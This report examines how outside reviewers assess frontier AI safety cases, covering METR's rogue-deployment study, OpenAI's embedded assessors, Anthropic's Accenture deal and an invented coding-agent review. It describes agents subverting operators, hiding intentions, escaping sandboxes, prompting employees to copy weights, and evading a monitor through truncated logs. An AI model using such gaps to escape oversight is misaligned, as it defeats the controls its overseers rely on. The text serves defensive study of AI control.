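A careful reviewer can partly make up for redactions and for missing evidence or interviews by declaring them. If the company withholds the training records from the reviewer of the coding agent's monitoring, she can list the assumption that training did not teach the agent to hide its intentions. A ban on sharing findings is harder to make up for, because the reviewers may not realise that they have anything to declare.

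Suppose the company hires one firm to review containment and another to review monitoring, and neither may discuss its work with the other. The containment firm learns that the logging system cuts off every entry after 8,000 characters. This does not help the agent break out, so the firm mentions it only in an appendix. The monitoring firm learns that the agent often states its intentions 10,000 or more characters into its reasoning. In the trials, staff gave the monitor complete transcripts, and it flagged 97 of 100 planted attempts. Both firms approve. But in daily use the monitor receives the shortened entries, which often lack the passage where the agent states its intentions.

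The monitoring firm had assumed that the log was complete. The containment firm could easily have corrected this but did not know that anyone was relying on the log being complete. The head of security receives one report and the head of monitoring the other, so no one at the company knows both facts. An integrating reviewer with access to both reports could find the conflict. The two firms could also find it if the company let them exchange their lists of assumptions and say which were false.

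### METR's report on four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of AI progress. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

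METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response, for accuracy or to add information.

In return, METR let any company withdraw silently at any point before it had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part for a while and left. This matters if companies with problems are more likely to leave. Suppose one company in five has a serious problem, and half of those withdraw while all the others stay. Only one in nine of the remaining companies would have one, so a reader would underestimate how common such problems are.

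The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. It states that, apart from the redactions it mentions, nothing important to those conclusions is missing. That assurance is useful to someone studying rogue deployments, but an integrating reviewer interested in something else, such as how quickly staff answer alerts, cannot tell whether a company removed the detail she needs.

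METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It objected to redactions only when it had a strong case, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions and considers the terms better than earlier ones.

OpenAI agreed to less in two other engagements that year. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI testing how it monitored its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while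 the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers had also agreed not to disclose the redacted material independently. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether it leaves out a minor technical detail or a reason to reject the conclusion.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, these embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess the alignment of its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access at his company.

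OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of the work, as thezvi quotes them, with the assessors' announcements, which are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

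| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access | Redaction and attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant training data, test results and monitoring records; staff chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information. Apollo needs an attestation, or its own confirmation, to publish what it learns from staff |
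| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on further agreement | A first phase limited to that run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | METR may publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI applies after a model's main training | Six weeks from early December; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
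| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Goodfire may publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Apollo's terms also limit it to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI still decides what counts as a security risk, and nearly everything about how a company monitors its agents could help an attacker.

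Readers are protected mainly by Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and if OpenAI declines to attest to an employee's statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. These rights fix the worst feature of the summer's monitoring review. Readers who learn of a refusal can lower their confidence accordingly, even though they still don't know what the evidence contains.

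Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that Transluce describes as independent. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including those on internal-only models. That makes the ban on publishing findings about internal-only models less damaging, although the public will have to rely on the committee to act. The ban would matter a great deal for the coding agent, which works only inside the company and might never have a public version.

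Transluce's announcement mentions no arrangement for sharing findings with the other three assessors. If all four sent their full findings to the committee, its members could compare them, provided they had the time and technical knowledge to do an integrating reviewer's work. If no one compares the findings, METR might interpret a training run using a test that Transluce has found to miss a certain kind of deception.

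### What none of the four will assess

None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a central task in Amodei's proposal. thezvi considers this a key omission. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as its example. METR's agreement is narrower than this request, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

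If the same four assessors reviewed the coding agent on these terms, they would leave out the following:

- whether the capability tests drew out everything the agent can do, including its skill at breaking out of a sandbox;
- whether the sandbox holds and the weights are safe from theft;
- whether staff read the monitor's flags in time;
- whether the component claims together support the top-level claim;
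- whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A first phase need not cover everything, and OpenAI says this one concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. But someone who hears that four independent organisations are assessing OpenAI may not realise how much of a safety case the assessments leave out. The assessments also overlap little. Apollo and METR might both notice misconduct during training, but each assessor will mostly be the only outsider examining its subject.

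### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The main objection in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is that the company under review controls too much of the review. OpenAI approves the individual assessors in many cases and decides which of its employees they may speak to. In October, METR had written that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

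Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

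These restrictions are serious because staff often know about problems that are not documented. An on-call engineer for the coding agent might complain to colleagues that she has stopped reading most of the flags. An assessor who can read staff messages could find the complaint by chance, but one who must request interviews by name would need a reason to choose that engineer. The engineer might also be less candid if her employer knew about the interview.

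OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list, and OpenAI has a process for attesting to things assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. CNA reports that AI companies also fear evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. The fear is reasonable, since staff messages contain a lot of confidential material unrelated to safety. It justifies security checks on assessors and controls on what they take away, but it is a weaker reason for letting OpenAI choose whom they interview.

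The argument became more bitter because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders. The three had worked closely with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of those investigators.

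The researchers say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another researcher, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why, when Altman had already promised much more.

Both sides have an interest in their version of events. If the researchers broke clear rules about confidential information, OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them, but their criticism of the terms could still be correct. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may also affect the assessments, because an employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably be more cautious, even in an interview the company has approved.

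The first news from the November engagements also concerned access. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. This comes from one short article in a minor outlet. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages, so the scope may still widen. None of the four appears to have published findings by 4 December, and Transluce's six weeks had barely begun.

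### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, promises access "comparable to an employee's". Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can follow its decisions about how to build and deploy models, speak directly to employees, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments, a task that none of OpenAI's four assessors has.

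Anthropic has therefore promised more than OpenAI but given fewer details. It acknowledges that many details are unsettled and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI's agreements are narrower, but Apollo and Transluce have published enough of their terms for outsiders to criticise them. Accenture's access might be much better, or it might shrink once lawyers write down the exceptions.

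The obvious objection is that Anthropic pays its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says it is paying directly for now because the work is important and urgent. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes embedded evaluators independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions. An AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies, and no payment should depend on its findings. A fixed fee from Anthropic would meet the payment condition. The condition on other business is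 harder for Accenture to meet, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. A critical report about a leading model could upset those clients as well as the model's developer, even if nobody says so to the evaluators.

Anthropic says its arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive. Anthropic plans to use other evaluators, and Accenture will work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but give it more relationships to protect. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as former White House adviser David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors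 and staff.

Evaluators can depend on a company without taking a fee. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but it uses OpenAI's computing power, devices and workspace, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it more access. Goodfire's position is less clear, because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's findings may be excellent, but an integrating reviewer should be wary of treating them as independent confirmation that OpenAI's training is safe.

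### How access limits a conclusion

Outside evaluators often receive limited model access, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares testing a model only through its answers to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison is a little unfair, because an evaluator can learn a lot by giving a coding agent real tasks and watching what it does. But she cannot learn this way what the company rewarded in training, or whether the company ran other tests that went badly.

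Readers need to know how deep a review went to judge how much to trust its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe that depth.

| Level | What auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
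| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

The levels separate how safe the system appears to be from how hard it would be for the company to mislead the auditors about it, two questions that people easily confuse. Even if an auditor at AAL-1 found no problems, her report would depend heavily on the company's honesty and the accuracy of its records. METR had to rely on both when Anthropic gave its mistaken first answer about training.

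Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole system or company, so several narrow reviews don't necessarily add up to AAL-2. Apollo's access to training data and unreleased models is deeper than many outside evaluators have had, but none of OpenAI's four assessors takes the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires.

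If a safety case depends on every component claim being true, a board should also be cautious about quoting the highest level any reviewer reached. Suppose one auditor reviews the coding agent's containment at AAL-2, but another can review its trained behaviour only at AAL-1. The top-level claim depends on both, so the company could still mislead everyone about the agent's safety by giving a false account of its training.

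Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when an assumption no longer holds, much like a conditional sign-off that names a model version. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. OpenAI's protocols for the four assessments also cover both subjects. Transluce will report its working conditions according to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

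Several contributors to the AAL proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from more auditing. The distinction between the levels is still useful. Deciding which level a review reached will be harder, especially if the company can influence the auditor who decides.

### Checking evidence without taking it away

Some information has to stay secret even from people who rely on the review. An evaluator may also have good reasons to delay publication. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which it reports to the developer before telling the public, from most other flaws in a model's behaviour. A company can use three methods to let outsiders check confidential evidence without releasing it, and these differ in how much the outsider still has to take on trust.

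#### Controlled reading rooms

In a controlled reading room, a reviewer reads confidential documents on the company's premises and leaves without copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team do this under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Researchers from METR and Redwood worked under similar conditions in the summer of 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices the researchers used never left the building.

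The reviewer sees real documents and can follow up anything that looks odd, which makes this method the most flexible. But she can't be sure the documents are complete, and her readers have to take her word for what she saw. A company can reduce the first problem by giving her an index of all relevant files before she chooses which ones to read. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if the file does. A regulator could later confirm that she had read the same version. A file the company leaves out of the index would still go unnoticed.

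The reviewer also knows the system only as it was during her visit. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this when they published their summary.

#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A company could use one to show that it ran an agreed test on a secret model:

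1. The reviewer supplies the test program, encrypted if the questions have to stay secret from the company.
2. The processor loads the program and the model's weights into protected memory and calculates a hash of each.
3. It runs the test and signs the result and both hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The reviewer checks the signature using a public certificate from the manufacturer.

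Engineers also call the signed result an attestation, although here it comes from the processor rather than the developer. It shows that a specific program produced the result using weights with a specific hash, without revealing the weights to the reviewer.

She still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. Researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial processors of this kind, and an AI company has physical access to its own machines, which makes some attacks easier. She also needs evidence that the coding agent in daily use has the same weights, instructions and tools as the model in the test.

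A company could also run the test repeatedly and submit only the best result. An unsafe model with a 10 percent chance of passing each run has an 88 percent chance of passing at least once in twenty independent runs. The reviewer can prevent this by requiring a record of every run or supplying fresh questions that the company can use only once. But even an honestly reported result from a single run does not show that the test measures the right thing, or that the model performed as well as it can.

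#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. A classic version from the 1980s applies to the coding agent's network. The company has to place its servers in three sealed zones so that no pair on an agreed list shares a zone. The company wants to prove to the reviewer that it has found such an arrangement without revealing the arrangement.

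The company randomly swaps the names of the three zones, writes each server's zone on a slip of paper and seals the slips in envelopes. The reviewer picks one forbidden pair and opens the envelopes for those two servers. If the zones differ, the company swaps the names again, prepares new envelopes and lets her pick again. In each round she learns only that the two servers are in different zones, which she already expected. Swapping the names prevents her from combining what she sees in different rounds.

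If the arrangement breaks the rule for at least one of m pairs, she has at least a 1 in m chance of catching it in each round. The chance that the company gets away with it for k rounds is therefore at most:

(1 − 1/m)ᵏ

With 100 forbidden pairs and 1,000 rounds, this is about one in 23,000. In practice, computers replace the envelopes with encrypted commitments.

The same principle works for calculations. A company could publish a hash of its model's weights and then prove that a model with this hash reaches a certain score on a test. The reviewer would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that carries it out, not a chip manufacturer. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the test, which makes it very expensive for a frontier model.

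The proof about the network also shows only that a suitable arrangement exists, not that engineers have put the servers in those zones or that the list of forbidden pairs is complete. To check those two things, the reviewer needs someone who can inspect the machines and someone who understands how an attacker might move between them.

Trusted hardware might also help when reviewers are not allowed to share their findings. The two firms that reviewed the coding agent could send their full reports to a program in protected memory that returns only a list of contradictions. A language model could compare the reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI in a similar way, to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. The model could find the conflict over the shortened log entries only if the containment firm had recorded the 8,000-character limit and the monitoring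 firm had stated that it assumed the log was complete. The firms would also have to trust the model to recognise that the two statements are connected.

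## Rules and proposals for who reviews and who approves

An outside assessor may read confidential evidence but have no say in whether a training run or release goes ahead. Written rules determine who gives approval, and they differ between companies and sometimes between two decisions about the same model.

### OpenAI's approvers

According to IT之家, a frontier reinforcement learning run under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines needs approval from several senior managers, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can stop it. The research managers running it are also responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI wants these duties to count in their performance reviews, so that training teams have their own reason to push for safety work.

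The same incentive could lead a manager to play down an incident. The guidelines offer some protection against this. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for transcripts of what agents do, so that nobody can edit them later. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also call for audits, escalation as incidents become more severe, and pre-mortems in which staff record their objections before a run.

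It is less clear how independent the vetoes are. OpenAI reorganised its safety and research teams in July 2026, and its head of safety systems now reports to a vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If that vice president favours a training run, the head of safety would have to oppose her own manager to veto it. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the change, saying safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Safety staff may well gain influence over the design of a run and still find it harder to block one. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management.

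These guidelines apply only to training. In its November account, OpenAI describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from different departments recommends safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group's options range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

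| Decision | Who advises or reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start a frontier reinforcement learning run | Several senior managers | The same managers, each with a veto |
| Move a model to the next stage | A safety review; the Safety Advisory Group "may" take part | OpenAI, with possible oversight by the board committee |
| Deploy a model that needs safeguards under the Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by the board committee |

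When OpenAI first set up such an advisory group in December 2023, the board could reverse the executives' release decisions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. This is a weaker check than requiring the board's approval, because the board has to learn of a problem and act in time.

OpenAI comes closest to a judgment on the whole model in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. Under the framework, OpenAI records why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. Systemic risks include, for example, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework also covers some internal uses where the risk comes from a model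 getting around oversight, so it could apply to the coding agent. The written justification resembles a conditional sign-off for the entire model. The Safety Advisory Group informs it, as do outside experts "as available and appropriate", which does not guarantee that any outsider will see it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the role of outside reviewers. In 2025, Anthropic had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether it followed the policy. Version 3, in force since February 2026, is built around risk reports. In some circumstances, it provides for outside experts to review a risk report with little or no redaction and publish their assessment of Anthropic's reasoning. These experts consider the company's whole argument about a risk, which is more than most outside assessors do, but they do not approve the model. The review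 is not automatic, and nobody had requested one for the August 2026 report.

Google DeepMind's framework relied on internal bodies when *All the lab's AI safety plans* compared the companies' policies in 2025. When a model reaches an alert threshold, DeepMind prepares a response plan, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve it. The framework names three councils as examples, two at DeepMind and one at Google, but joins them with "and/or", so a reader cannot tell in advance which council will decide or whether one council's approval would be enough. These bodies approve the response to a threshold, so their approval could leave out risks that the thresholds do not cover.

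### Confirming, testing and checking compliance

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes three types of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the developer's assessment, testing the same safety claims by other methods (which it calls robustness), and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It divides confirmation into three kinds. The examples below apply the categories to the coding agent.

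| Type of assessment | What an assessor of the coding agent might do | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: replication | Rerun the monitor's trials with the same planted misconduct | Misconduct unlike anything in the trials |
| Confirmation: methodology review | Ask whether the planted misconduct resembles real sabotage | Mistakes in how staff ran the trials |
| Confirmation: holistic review | Check whether the evidence and assumptions support the top-level claim | False results that look plausible on paper |
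| Robustness | Design her own attacks on the monitor | Errors in parts of the argument she did not test |
| Supplementation | Write break-in tests that the company cannot write itself | Weaknesses in her own tests |

A holistic review, which may include analyzing a safety case, is the only one of these assessments that resembles an integrating reviewer's work. The Forum says such a review works best with plenty of time and repeated exchanges with the developer, which the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did not have. Replication is narrower but often reveals subtle errors, such as results that change with small changes in a prompt's wording. The Forum insists that outside assessments complement a developer's internal processes rather than replace them. This position is in its members' interest, but developers also know their own systems best.

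Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider a different kind of review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In their "minimalist" version, one of the four largest accounting firms reads public documents and organisation charts. The company acknowledges that the review took place but does not have to delay anything if it fails the review. In the "comprehensive" version, the accountants work with domain experts, examine technical systems as well as documents, and repeat the review every year. The company shares detailed results with important outsiders and delays some actions until it complies in key areas.

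The two classifications can overlap. A compliance reviewer might rerun a test to confirm that the company performed it as promised, but this does not show that the company follows the rest of its framework. Homewood and colleagues also suggest hybrid teams, such as an accounting firm working with an evaluation firm like METR. METR employed one of the co-authors, but the proposal makes sense because accountants know how to test whether staff follow a procedure, and evaluators can judge whether a model test is informative.

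#### Why compliance is not endorsement

Suppose the AI company promises in its framework that trained staff will answer every flag from the monitor within fifteen minutes, and that it will run drills each quarter. A compliance reviewer checks the training certificates, watches a drill and correctly finds that the company kept both promises. But the agent is still unsafe, because the framework doesn't limit the number of flags and the reviewer has no reason to ask what happens when there are two hundred in a shift.

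The opposite can happen too. A company that publishes a report a month late has broken its framework without making any model more dangerous.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, which concerns whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. A favourable adequacy review does not endorse a safety case, because it judges a policy for many models and not the claim about this one agent. A compliance review mostly concerns what the company has already done, and it can provide good evidence for a component claim, such as the claim that staff follow the rota. Homewood and colleagues add that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, although others may censor themselves.

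### What the law asks

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs has to determine whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable before going ahead, and explain why in a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer therefore has to judge the model as a whole. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. These evaluators supply evidence, but the code does not ask them to approve the model.

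American state law is developing quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed two California bills on auditing that the legislature had passed and the governor had not yet decided on. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes both for OpenAI, an interested party:

- **SB 813** would create a process for designating independent organisations that are qualified to assess AI risks. As Lehane describes it, the bill concerns who is competent to assess a system, and nobody would have to judge a whole one.
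- **AB 1405** would set registration, independence, transparency and accountability requirements for AI auditors. It could make an auditor answerable for how she works, but his description does not say that her audit must cover the whole system.

Lehane also says that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315. He groups it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as a source of "common safeguards" that other states should adopt, but he doesn't describe its contents, so his account doesn't show whether it requires anyone to judge a whole system. Of the state laws and bills on frontier AI safety that he lists, he mentions independent audits only for a Massachusetts bill. OpenAI would prefer federal rules on independent assessment, so that assessors everywhere face the same standards for qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

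In a divided review, a register of qualified organisations would still help a company find a competent security firm, and independence rules would make the firm's signature more credible. But if five registered auditors each examine one part of the coding agent, the company could meet every rule on auditors without anyone having compared the parts.

#### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is not legally binding. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro, and presents its four embedded assessments as part of meeting it. An auditor could find that every control works as described without asking whether the controls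 together are enough. A board committee would be better placed to ask that, if it received all the findings. In a statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, so the decision remains with the company.

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could write a common rule on who must judge a safety case as a whole. Such a rule would be easier for companies to accept if their competitors followed it too.

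### An illustration: one complete review of the coding agent

The company, the reviewers and all the figures in this review are invented. The company wants to use version 1 of its coding agent on twenty internal projects for six months.

#### Assigning the parts

On the first day, the company freezes the versions of the agent, monitor and sandbox, and gives all reviewers the same safety case. Each part has one reviewer. A second reader then examines only the pages relevant to her own work.

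| Part | First reviewer | Second reader, and what she reads |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | An outside evaluation firm | Containment reviewer: tests of breaking out |
| Trained behaviour | An alignment researcher from another team | Monitoring reviewer: what automated graders could see during training |
| Monitoring | An outside monitoring specialist | Operations reviewer: the number of flags |
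| Containment and access control | A security firm | Monitoring reviewer: the log |
| Human operations and incident response | A specialist in emergency call centres | Containment reviewer: how staff stop the agent |
| Hazards and contracts between parts | The integrating reviewer | Her deputy: half of the contracts, chosen at random |

Everyone lists her doubts before talking to the others, and the company keeps these lists. The five first reviewers get ten days each, their second readers get three days for each part, the integrating reviewer gets fifteen days, and her deputy gets six. The total is 86 person-days, compared with 50 for a review in which five specialists each read one part and nobody compares the parts. The overlap should make up for some of the extra time by catching flaws that a lone specialist misses.

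#### The register of interface assumptions

Each reviewer lists what she had to assume about other parts of the system. The integrating reviewer puts these assumptions in a register and finds someone to check each one. All reviewers can read the register and add to it, so the integrating reviewer does not control what goes in.

| | Assumption | Who relies on it | Who checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
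| 1 | The log keeps everything the agent writes | Monitoring | Containment | False. The system cut off entries after 8,000 characters. Staff removed the limit and repeated the monitor's trials |
| 2 | Training did not teach the agent to hide its intentions | Monitoring | Trained behaviour | Records support it for the final training run. For earlier runs there is only an attestation |
| 3 | Staff receive at most thirty flags a shift | Operations | Monitoring | False. At the setting that meets the detection target, twenty projects produce two hundred |
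| 4 | The agent needs at least twenty minutes to break out | Contract between monitoring and containment | Capability tests | True in all forty attempts |
| 5 | No employee will copy the weights because the agent asks her to | Containment | At first, nobody | Security staff add a rule that two people must approve every copy |

The monitoring reviewer found the problem with the log because she was its second reader. The integrating reviewer added the fifth assumption herself after asking whether any route to theft bypassed all five safeguards.

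The third problem has no quick technical solution. A less sensitive monitor would miss its target, and new staff would need months of training. But the number of flags rises with the agent's workload, so the company reduces its request from twenty projects to two, which should produce about twenty flags a shift. It chooses two that involve no code for training models.

#### A conditional sign-off

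After the repeated trials, the monitoring reviewer signs this statement:

> I examined the monitoring module for version 1 of the agent and version 1 of the monitor, and found that the monitor flags at least 95 percent of break-out attempts within two minutes of when they first appear in the log. This finding depends on assumptions 1 and 2 in the register, which other reviewers checked. I am not judging whether the agent as a whole is safe to use. My sign-off lapses after three months, or earlier if the agent, monitor or log changes or either assumption proves false.

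The first sentence identifies a claim that someone could later show to be wrong. "I have reviewed the monitoring and have no concerns" would be easier to sign, but the integrating reviewer would learn almost nothing from it.

#### Dissent and decision

Two reviewers disagree with parts of the safety case. The containment reviewer thinks forty break-out attempts are too few to support assumption 4. If 7 percent of all attempts took less than twenty minutes, the chance of seeing none of these in forty attempts would be:

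0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

The test results do not rule out that about one attempt in fourteen is fast, and staff might need more than eighteen minutes to stop a fast attempt.

The alignment researcher has a vaguer objection. She is only 70 percent confident that the agent does not try to subvert its operators, but she can't name a flaw in the evidence. Under the company's rules, such a doubt does not block approval, but it entitles her to direct ten more person-days of testing. She finds nothing and raises her confidence to 80 percent, but still refuses to sign.

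Three people make the decision: the head of research, the head of security and a board member who doesn't work for the company. Each can veto the agent but must give reasons in writing. They receive the original dissents as well as the integrating reviewer's summary, because a summary could unintentionally soften an objection.

The approvers accept the containment reviewer's point and require the agent to pause automatically whenever the monitor flags a break-out attempt. With only two projects, the false alarms are tolerable, and the time to stop a flagged attempt falls from eighteen minutes to just over two. The monitoring and operations reviewers test the pause and amend their sign-offs. The approvers tell the alignment researcher in writing that they are not relying on her component claim for this limited use. They then have to ask what would happen if the agent did turn against its operators.

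The integrating reviewer concludes that one attempt in twenty could go unflagged, and that the agent might then get out of the sandbox. It would find no training code or password for the weights there, but it might reach outside systems. She therefore states that the safety case does not yet support the top-level claim on attacks. The company moves the two projects to a computing cluster with no internet connection, and the security firm checks the move. The integrating reviewer then signs a statement that the remaining component claims, if true, support the top-level claim for this use.

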